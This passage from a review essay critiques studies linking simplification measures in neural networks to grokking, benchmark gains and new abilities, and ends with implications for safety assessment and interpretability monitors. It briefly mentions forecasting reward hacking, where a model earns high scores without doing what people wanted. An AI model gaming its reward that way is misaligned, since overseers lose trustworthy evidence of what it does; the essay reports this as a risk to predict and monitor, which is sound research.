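Early in training, nearly all texts took the same pathway. The pathways then diverged, but after the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the pathways within that group grew more alike again. Early layers changed most, while pathways in the final layer grew less alike. As a control, the pathways of mathematics texts were compared with those of code. The distance between them rose and fell without a steady decline, so the router wasn't simply sending everything to the same experts.

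The plateau is largely a result of how the researchers selected the texts. They call a text memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. This rule selects texts whose loss is flat, and it can be applied only after training ends. The threshold is also loose. Tests on chemistry used values from 1.5 to 2.0 nats per token, at which the correct token typically has a probability of 14 to 22%. "Already fitted" describes such texts better than "memorized", and the model may not yet have reached some of them in its single pass through the data.

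The delayed jump in benchmark accuracy has a similar problem. Li, Fan and Zhou grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently. Each group's accuracy was therefore bound to rise around that checkpoint, and the sharpness of the rise should not be counted as a result. They then matched groups of questions to groups of training texts by similarity of content, and the order of events within a matched pair is a finding.

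#### How many checkpoints?

The striking result is the correlation between the pathway measures and benchmark accuracy, which ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 in size. The correlations use only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the paper doesn't state how many of the ten that left. The rank correlations allow an estimate. If two measures put n checkpoints in the same order except that accuracy has one tie, the rank correlation is

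√(1 − 6/(n³ − n))

For n = 4, 5 and 6, this gives 0.9487, 0.9747 and 0.9856, which are exactly the values in the paper.

| Domain | Distance, ordinary correlation | Distance, rank correlation | Consistency, ordinary correlation | Consistency, rank correlation | Checkpoints that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.9471 | −0.9487 | 0.9246 | 0.9487 | 4 |
| Code | −0.9290 | −0.9276 | 0.9786 | 0.9856 | 6 |
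| Common sense | −0.9821 | −0.9747 | 0.9804 | 0.9747 | 5 |
| Chemistry | −0.9254 | −0.9487 | 0.9917 | 0.9487 | 4 |

Five checkpoints with two ties would also give 0.9487, so the count for mathematics and chemistry could be five. For code, −0.9276 fits six checkpoints with one tie and one neighbouring pair out of order. The training-loss and validation-loss figures for code fit five checkpoints, so the comparison between loss and pathways may not use the same checkpoints for both.

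With so few points, very different quantities can look like excellent predictors. In chemistry, the training loss had a rank correlation of 0.9487 with accuracy, exactly as strong as the correlations for the pathway measures. The correlation was positive, so accuracy was higher when the loss was higher, but this does not show that raising the loss improves accuracy in chemistry.

The researchers repeated the study on a 55-million-parameter model they trained themselves. They report using all ten checkpoints in this analysis, but without ties, ten checkpoints cannot produce rank correlations such as 0.9 and 0.8, whereas five can. The repetition supports the basic observation that pathways grow more alike after the loss on a text levels off, but it adds little evidence that this similarity tracks accuracy.

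### When two curves both drift

The main problem with these correlations is that accuracy tends to rise during training, so any measure that also moves steadily in one direction will correlate with it, whatever the reason. More checkpoints would not solve this. An invented run with five checkpoints illustrates the problem.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 30 | 34 | 37 | 39 | 40 |
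| Complexity measure | 100 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 90 |

Accuracy has a correlation of −0.89 with complexity, and the rank correlation is −1. But accuracy has a correlation of 0.97 with the checkpoint number, so the checkpoint number predicts accuracy better than complexity does.

The changes from one checkpoint to the next are more informative. Accuracy rises by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, while complexity falls by 1, 2, 3 and 4. Complexity falls most when accuracy rises least, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the correlation of −0.89.

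Choosing only checkpoints from the period when accuracy is rising, as the OLMoE study did, makes a high correlation even more likely. Ordinary p-values are unreliable here because they are calculated as if checkpoints were independent. The p-values that Li, Agrawal and colleagues report for SciQ correspond to about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model, all from one run, and each checkpoint differs only slightly from the one before.

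Someone with a single run can at least report how well the step number alone predicts accuracy, and correlate the changes in complexity and accuracy between checkpoints as well as their values. The changes will be noisy if there are few checkpoints, but if the relationship disappears entirely once the trend is removed, the trend probably explains it. With several runs, a better test is to compare them at the same step. If the relationship is real, the runs with lower complexity should have higher accuracy. A shared trend can't produce that result, because every run has trained for the same time.

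Comparing finished models also avoids the time trend. Across 47 open models, Conklin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between their optimality score and average performance on six benchmarks. This is lower than the figures for OLMoE but more convincing. They also repeated the analysis controlling for the number of parameters. The models still differ in training data and recipe, and either could make a model both more compressed and more accurate.

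### Delayed grammatical generalization

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, recreated the split between training and test examples in single-pass pretraining. For each BLiMP sentence pair, they took the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted the pair as exposed if either version of the phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

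The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They trained the 60-million-parameter model with three seeds. For five grammatical patterns, its accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs. A sixth pattern qualified for the analysis but showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of the main results.

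They compared the delays with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes, which rarely produced gaps as large. But random splits don't control for word frequency. Phrases that occur in the training text will tend to contain more common words, which a model learns sooner anyway. The exposed group also includes phrases that first appeared late in training, possibly after the model had already learned the pattern.

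#### Shorter codes, more dimensions

During the delay, the code length of the unexposed phrases fell substantially for most of the patterns, and it changed little afterwards. The code length of a phrase is the number of bits the model needs to encode it, which is the cross-entropy loss summed over the phrase's tokens and converted from nats to bits. The fall means that the model got better at predicting these phrases. Code length is different from the description length of the network, so the fall doesn't show whether the network became simpler.

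The internal measure moved the other way. For each sentence pair, Muckatira and colleagues computed a concept vector by subtracting the last-layer activations for the unacceptable sentence from those for the acceptable one. The effective rank of these vectors fluctuated during the delay but was higher afterwards than at the start for all five patterns, so by this measure the model's handling of grammar had spread out. Attention meanwhile became more specialized, with the largest increases in attention to the relevant context word confined to a few heads.

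The training loss fell smoothly throughout, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, so it wasn't flat. But the curve didn't show when the model learned each pattern, and POLCA is designed to detect learning that the overall loss hides in this way.

#### Reconciling the results

Grammar improved while an effective rank rose, whereas trivia accuracy improved while an effective rank fell. This difference may be due to timing. The grammar experiment stopped after 200 million tokens, 0.2% of the number Cheng and colleagues used to train their model, and the activations of larger models also expand during part of early training.

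The other reason is that the two studies measured different things. Subtracting one sentence's activations from its partner's removes what the two sentences share, such as the topic. Suppose topic has a variance of 10 in one direction and grammar has a variance of 4 in another. Later in training, the variance from topic has grown to 100, and the variance from grammar has spread over four directions, with 1 in each.

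| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of all activations | 1.82 | 1.24 |
| Effective rank of the grammatical differences | 1 | 4 |

The same network has become simpler by the first measure and more complex by the second, and both figures are correct.

A report that effective rank fell during a training run is incomplete unless the researcher specifies whether the vectors are activations or differences between activations. It is also easy to find a match between some internal curve and some benchmark afterwards. Researchers can choose from weights, activations, concept vectors, pathways and attention heads, and can interpret either a rise or a fall as progress, so one of these measures will usually turn at about the time the benchmark changes. A researcher who wants to use a measure to forecast benchmark results has to choose it and the expected direction of change before those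 results come in.

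## Testing whether simplification predicts generalization or new capabilities

The claim that simplification predicts improvement can mean four things, each of which needs its own test: the two occur together, simplification comes first, simplification can be used to forecast improvement, or simplification causes improvement.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Simplification accompanies improvement | The measure falls further in runs that improve than in runs that don't |
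| Simplification precedes improvement | With both events defined in advance, the fall comes first by more than the gap between checkpoints |
| Simplification forecasts improvement | A threshold fixed in advance gives early warning on new runs, with few false alarms on runs that never improve |
| Simplification causes improvement | Blocking the fall delays or prevents the improvement, and an equally disruptive change that leaves the fall alone does not |

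A signal can consistently appear before generalization without predicting it. For example, perfect training accuracy comes before grokking whenever it occurs, but it can't be used to forecast grokking because networks that never grok also reach it.

The rate of false alarms that people can tolerate depends on how common the event is. Suppose an alarm goes off in 90% of the runs that will improve and in 5% of those that won't. If 30% of runs improve, 89% of alarms are correct, but if only 1% improve, just 15% of alarms are correct. Grokking researchers choose settings in which many runs grok, so an alarm that works well for them could be wrong most of the time when used to predict a rare ability.

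### Activations before grokking, embeddings after it

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* provides the best-known evidence that simplification comes before generalization. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on a fifth of the table for addition modulo 97, using ten random seeds. Every 200 steps, they ran 512 training questions through the network and computed the normalized entropy of the activations just before the output layer. The entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. For a layer of 128 units, this is a drop in effective rank from about 44 to 19. In all ten runs, the entropy fell rapidly before grokking, on average 1,020 steps earlier, and grokking came at step 14,360 on average. With only ten runs, the results are still compatible with the fall coming first as little as 69% of the time.

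The length of this lead depends on how the researchers dated the two events. They dated the collapse by an entropy drop of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps, and grokking by test accuracy reaching 99%, which happens near the end of its rise. Test accuracy may already have been rising when the entropy dropped, and a lower accuracy threshold would shorten the lead.

The 1,020-step figure also refers to the rapid drop in entropy, not to the threshold of 0.609, although the two are conflated in the paper's summary. The threshold is the average entropy at grokking, so some runs grok before reaching it. In three of five replication runs, entropy at grokking was still above 0.609. On a second kind of task, composing permutations of five objects, the rapid drop came before grokking in only five of ten runs. The researchers attribute this to the 1,000-step detection window, which is long for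 networks that grokked at around step 4,400.

Truong Xuan Khanh, the first author of that study, also wrote *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, which found that a large part of the simplification happened after grokking. Its main experiment trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with six seeds at each of several fixed weight norms. The effective rank of the embedding settled a median of 17,000 steps after grokking on multiplication and 18,000 on addition. This delay was about as long as the networks had taken to grok.

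The lag is measured from grokking to the step at which 90% of the remaining fall is complete. The search for that step starts at grokking, so the lag cannot be negative and only its size is evidence. Here too, the result depends on the definition, since the lag grows from 0.65 times the grokking time with an 80% threshold to 1.46 times with a 95% threshold.

Both results can hold in one network, because the entropy study measured when the entropy of activations near the output began to fall rapidly, while the audit measured when the embedding weights near the input stopped slowly losing directions. The activations can concentrate on a few directions before the network generalizes, and the embedding can continue to lose directions that are no longer needed afterward. The entropy data are consistent with this, since entropy kept falling after grokking in all ten runs, by another 0.039 on average.

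#### Layer normalization and the lag

How much simplification remains at grokking depends partly on the architecture. Khanh measured the share of the embedding's total fall in rank that was complete by then:

share = (initial rank − rank at grokking) / (initial rank − final rank)

If the rank starts at 60, has fallen to 20 at grokking and ends at 10, the share is 40/50, or 0.8. The share was 0.87 in a transformer without normalization layers, 0.25 in the same transformer with layer normalization, and 0.66 in the two-layer network. Adding normalization moved most of the compression to after grokking and lengthened the lag, but this comparison used few seeds, so the exact figures could easily change.

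One possible explanation for the delay was that normalization lets a network answer correctly whatever the scale of its embedding, so the embedding can compress later. Khanh set the criteria for this explanation in advance, then tested a network that normalized only the scale of the embedding's output. That network's share was 0.90, so scale alone doesn't account for the delay.

The audit also shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. On addition, the rank correlation between weight norm and settling time was 0.95 with five norms but only 0.29 with nine. In a second pattern, two-layer networks held at larger norms always ended with a lower rank. This pattern was absent in a transformer, and it reversed when weight decay controlled the weights instead of a fixed norm.

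Getting an early warning therefore requires choosing both the layer and the measure carefully. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* describes another study in which a measure of synchrony between Fourier components reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. If an embedding's rank had been logged in the same run, most of its fall might have come after that point.

### From lead time to forecast

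The entropy study also offers a formula for the number of steps left until grokking, ΔT, given the current entropy H:

ΔT ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The forecast is about 5,500 more steps before grokking at an entropy of 0.709, and about 1,750 at 0.659. The reported average error of 4.1% is for forecasts made just before grokking, when predicting that it will happen at the next measurement would be off by only about 1%. Over the whole run, the median error was 21%, and 95% of forecasts should fall within about 6,000 steps of the actual step.

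They also report an average warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast that came within 20% of the true grokking time. But nobody could know that this forecast was accurate until the run had grokked. A much simpler method can sometimes come within 20% before training starts. The five replication runs grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. Predicting each one from the median of the other four gives an error below 20% in three cases.

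The researchers compared entropy with other predictors and found that it explained about half the variance in the time remaining before grokking, while the weight norm explained 7%. They did not include the step number in the comparison. Judging by the five grokking times above, a linear fit to the step number would explain about 12% of the variance across all five runs, but 89% with the slowest run excluded. Entropy would therefore be most useful if it could identify the slow runs early.

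#### Runs that never improve

The entropy signal gave a false alarm in a multilayer perceptron trained on addition modulo 41. Entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The activations had concentrated on a few directions almost uncorrelated with the Fourier waves useful for addition. The researchers suggest that this architecture is unsuited to the task, but the two-layer multilayer perceptrons in Khanh's audit did grok modular addition, so the cause must be something more specific about the set-up.

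Many studies of early warning signals include too few runs that don't grok. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tracked a "commutator defect", which measures how much the result of two gradient updates depends on their order. Among runs that grokked, the defect rose beforehand in 14 of 15 on a task with nested brackets and in 11 of 12 on a task of turning commands into actions. Only one run on each task didn't grok, so the study provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

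It also found that the warning came further ahead of grokking in slower runs, with a lead nearly proportional to the grokking time. A warning that carried no information would produce the same pattern. If it always came at step 500, the lead would be 4,500 steps in a run that grokked at step 5,000 and 49,500 in one that grokked at step 50,000.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested an alarm on a better balance of runs, all with new seeds, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. It reported lead times and false alarms together. Lower thresholds gave earlier warnings but more false alarms, and higher ones missed some grokking runs or warned late. With only 12 runs that did not grok, even an alarm that never went off in any of them could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

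#### Forecasts made in advance

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for forecasting. The researchers built a forecaster from 466 existing grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, combining several measures chosen for their suspected role in grokking. On held-out seeds, it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, with no "structural" false alarms. They then registered four predictions before starting new runs, including runs at a fixed weight norm that the forecaster had never seen. All four predictions succeeded, and the median warning was 18,000 steps, above the 5,200-step threshold they had set.

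In the same paper, a forecaster based on the weight norm worked in ordinary runs, but its median warning time fell to zero when the researchers trained it only on those runs and tested it on runs with an altered training procedure. The combined forecaster failed in the same way when they tuned it to avoid false alarms, because it relied on features that the alterations changed.

A second signal, computed from the network's spectrum without labels, gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation, but it raised false alarms in the preregistered test, and the researchers dropped it. On another set of algorithmic tasks, they included runs in which the internal structure was complete but something blocked the network from generalizing. No forecaster could keep false alarms to 5% on these tasks, because the blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before improving.

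These results show that forecasting is possible in small networks when new runs resemble old ones. They also show that a long warning time in one set of runs isn't enough to validate a signal. The spectral signal initially gave nearly twice as much warning as the successful forecaster, but it lost that advantage when tested on fresh data.

### Blocking the fall in entropy

To test for a cause, the entropy study interfered with the activations during training. At every step, the researchers blended each example's activations zᵢ with those of another example in the batch, zⱼ:

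z̃ᵢ = 0.9zᵢ + 0.1zⱼ

According to the paper, this kept the entropy from collapsing. All ten networks still grokked, but on average about 5,020 steps later than in ordinary runs (p = 0.044). The evidence for this delay is weaker than it looks because the test was one-sided.

Mixing could also have delayed grokking by changing the weight norm. The researchers therefore trained 30 more networks with mixing while rescaling their weights to follow the norm of ordinary runs. Of these, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, on average 8,304 steps later than ordinary networks (p = 0.00005). The average leaves out the two networks that hadn't grokked by then, so it understates the delay.

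The researchers conclude that the fall in entropy, rather than the norm, drives grokking. The norm-matched runs are good evidence that mixing delays grokking for some reason other than a change in the total norm, but they don't isolate the effect of entropy, because mixing doesn't raise it directly. If the two examples are independent, blending them multiplies the covariance matrix of the activations by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which shrinks every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves the normalized entropy unchanged.

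Mixing must therefore affect the entropy through what the network learns. It also adds a tenth of the wrong example to every input of the output layer, which makes the task harder and could delay grokking by itself. The slower fall in entropy might then result from slower learning. The researchers acknowledge other possible side effects, such as changes to the gradients and the optimizer's running averages.

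The experiment also lacks a group with rescaled weights and no mixing. Mixed networks with matched norms took about 3,200 steps longer to grok than mixed networks without the rescaling, so the rescaling may have caused some of the delay. Other experiments have found that clamping the norm can greatly change when networks grok.

A better control would disturb the activations just as much but let their entropy fall normally. If those networks grokked on time, the case for entropy as a cause would be much stronger. If they were equally late, the delay would come from the disturbance. The researchers also call the entropy collapse necessary for grokking, but that is hard to defend if mixing really held the entropy above the threshold, because ten networks grokked anyway.

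### Language models with equal pretraining loss

The most direct way to test whether something other than the loss matters in language models is to compare models with the same loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* did this with artificial text from three sources whose probabilities the researchers could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which emits words as it moves between hidden states), and an existing language model, OPT. Because the researchers knew the true probability of every missing word, they also knew the lowest loss any model could reach (3.196 for the grammar).

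They trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to this minimum. They then tested the models on other tasks, mostly by training a simple linear classifier on the internal representations. For the grammar, the tasks were to identify symbols at different places in a sentence's parse tree. Three comparisons produced models with almost the same loss but different accuracy:

- Later checkpoints of the same run did better than earlier ones, after the loss had converged.
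- Larger models did better than smaller ones, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.
- Ordinary training did better than adversarial training, which added an objective designed to make the representations less useful for other tasks without raising the pretraining loss.

The researchers also evaluated a hypothetical model that represents a sentence as a table of the exact probabilities for its missing words. The ordinary and adversarial models below have 235 million parameters.

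| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on grammar task A | Accuracy on grammar task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks, so a model can evidently predict the right probabilities without having representations that are useful for other tasks.

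#### Flatness as the missing measure

The researchers looked for an internal measure that could explain these differences and chose the trace of the Hessian, which is lower at flatter minima. In all three comparisons, a lower trace went with higher accuracy. As training continued past convergence, the trace fell and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on a grammar task and 4.0 points on a hidden Markov task. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As model size increased on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers treated each small model as a large one with duplicated weights.

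They also give a reason for the trace to fall. Even a perfect language model can't predict a missing word with certainty, so its gradients never stop fluctuating. When the model's probabilities are exactly right, the covariance matrix of these fluctuations equals the Hessian. The noise is then strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and SGD drifts along the set of minima towards a lower trace. The earlier theory of Li, Wang and Arora relied on added label noise to produce this drift, but here none is needed.

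They prove that, for a small language of matching brackets, the flatter solution is also the more useful one. A one-layer transformer can predict a missing bracket either with two neurons that count the difference between opening and closing brackets or with many random neurons whose outputs partly cancel. The counting solution is flatter, and its features also work on strings where the brackets don't match. Given n examples of this new task, the model has a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of learning it perfectly, which is at least 99.9% for ten examples.

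The experiments are good evidence that the loss leaves out something important, at least near its minimum, but weaker evidence that flatness is the cause. None of them changed flatness alone, and the adversarial objective targeted the representations directly, so it could have lowered accuracy and raised the trace independently. The models were also trained with AdamW, while the theory covers SGD, and Adam can favour a different kind of flatness. Real language models remain well above the minimum loss for their text, and the researchers say that reaching it on real data isn't yet practical.

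#### Later challenges to flatness

In Xu and colleagues' solvable model, the task and the label noise determine the final sharpness, whatever the starting weights. Two runs on the same data can therefore end equally sharp, even though sharpness fell in the run that started sharp and rose in the one that started flat. Because the direction of change depends on where training began, a falling trace can't be used to tell which network is better.

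Their result can be reconciled with the drift towards flatness in language models, because in both cases SGD settles where its gradients fluctuate least. When a language model's probabilities are exactly right, the size of those fluctuations is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so the solution with the smallest fluctuations is also the flattest. In Xu and colleagues' regression model, it isn't the flattest because the label noise is unequal. Real pretraining meets neither set of conditions exactly, so we can't tell from theory alone whether it leads to flatter or sharper models.

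A practitioner can still log the trace, but its relation to downstream accuracy needs testing on new models with the same loss, especially since the scale of the weights alone can change the trace.

### When test accuracy collapses after grokking

Most grokking experiments stop soon after the network generalizes. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) instead trained a three-layer network for 10 million steps. They used 1,000 handwritten digits, no weight decay, and starting weights eight times the usual size. Training accuracy was perfect by step 100,000, and test accuracy peaked at around step 1 million. Test accuracy then fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call anti-grokking.

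This decline differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced, which required weight decay and a smaller training set. Here the training data never changed, and a weight decay of 0.01 prevented most of the decline, so a run with ordinary regularization may be much less prone to it.

Several measures that had accompanied the improvement gave no distinct sign of the collapse:

| Measure | While the network generalized | During the collapse |
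|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Rose | Kept rising |
| Share of inactive neurons | Rose | Mostly kept rising |
| Change in output after deleting 10% of weights | Fell | Stayed low |

A fourth measure, the entropy of the absolute weights, fell sharply during the collapse, although an earlier study had proposed such a fall as a sign of generalization. Someone who took more inactive neurons or lower entropy as a sign of progress would have thought the network was improving while it lost half its accuracy.

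Prakash and Martin recommend a different measure, which describes how unevenly a layer spreads its strength. They fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues of each weight matrix multiplied by its transpose, so that the density of eigenvalues of size x is proportional to

x^(−α)

The lower α is, the more a few directions dominate. Averaged over two layers, α was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. The spectrum kept becoming more uneven while test accuracy rose and then fell. They argue that the ideal value is 2 and that anything lower indicates overfitting, but the average at peak accuracy was 2.9.

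Their 2025 paper presents the drop below 2 as an early warning. The extended study, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), reports that the drop came just after the large fall in accuracy, and uses "correlation traps" as its main signal. To find these traps, Prakash and Martin randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern, and look for eigenvalues that are still too large for a random matrix. These outliers come from abnormal weights. The traps were numerous after the collapse, averaging 7.5 in the first layer.

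It is unclear how early the traps appear. The 2025 paper's table lists one in each layer at peak accuracy, and the 2026 table lists none. The network with weight decay also ended with two traps in its first layer and one in its second, although its accuracy barely declined. Using traps to warn of a collapse would therefore have produced a false alarm in that run.

The extended study also found a collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. Traps appeared again, but α rose after the peak, reaching 3.1 in the embedding. Whether α rises or falls therefore depends on the network. Prakash and Martin also found many layers with α below 2 in two of OpenAI's open language models. They suggest that this could harm performance but didn't test whether it does. Martin created WeightWatcher, the software that computes both measures, so a replication by another group would be especially useful.

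These two networks show that high test accuracy after grokking can later collapse, and that a simplification measure can keep moving in the same direction while accuracy falls. Two networks are too few to estimate how common such collapses are. The entropy study ended at 50,000 steps, so it couldn't have detected a collapse this late.

### Forecasting a particular ability

When researchers forecast grokking, they choose the task and already know how to test for the ability, whereas a language model can acquire abilities that nobody listed in advance. None of the studies above used a fall in complexity to predict when a language model would acquire a particular new ability and then confirmed the prediction. The correlations from OLMoE, for example, came from matching pathways to benchmark results after training.

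The survey by Barez and colleagues describes more success with methods that don't measure simplification. In one, researchers fine-tune small models on a target task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this effect grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Another method extrapolates the rate of rare harmful behaviour from a small sample of queries to as many as a thousand times more. A third used training measurements, such as the diversity of a model's outputs, to predict reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted. Its predictions scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

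Internal signals can sometimes precede new abilities in language models too. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which circuits for recalling facts formed while factual accuracy was flat, shortly before it rose. But a network can become more complex by some measures while it forms a circuit, so this isn't necessarily evidence of simplification. According to the survey, most abilities appear at similar stages across seeds, but some runs differ substantially, so a lead time measured on one seed may not hold for another.

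### Loss curves and checkpoints in safety assessment

A model can change in ways that matter for safety while its loss stays flat. In the equal-loss experiments, models became better at other tasks after the pretraining loss had converged, and the same could happen with a dangerous ability. Lost accuracy is also a risk, since the regression transformer became less accurate on rare inputs as it simplified. A safety assessment therefore covers only the checkpoint tested, and the assessor needs to repeat it on the version that people will use, even if the loss has barely changed.

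The same applies to explanations of how a model works. Barez and colleagues note that the parts of a network that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. A monitor attached to particular neurons may therefore stop working during a plateau, even though the model's answers look unchanged. Assessors would catch this by re-running the monitor's tests at later checkpoints.

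Simplification measures are more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is safe. If the effective rank of a layer starts to fall on a plateau, an assessor could save extra checkpoints and run the full set of evaluations on them, including a short fine-tuning run to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. A false alarm wastes some computation, but treating the absence of a signal as proof that nothing has changed is much riskier. The weight-norm forecaster stopped giving a signal as soon as researchers altered the training procedure, and developers alter theirs often.

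A developer who wants to use such a signal as a safeguard has to write down the measure, layer, threshold and response before training begins, then count the misses and false alarms across later runs. Barez and colleagues outline a similar loop, in which developers respond to a crossed threshold by changing the training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint, then run new tests. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system runs the whole loop at scale.
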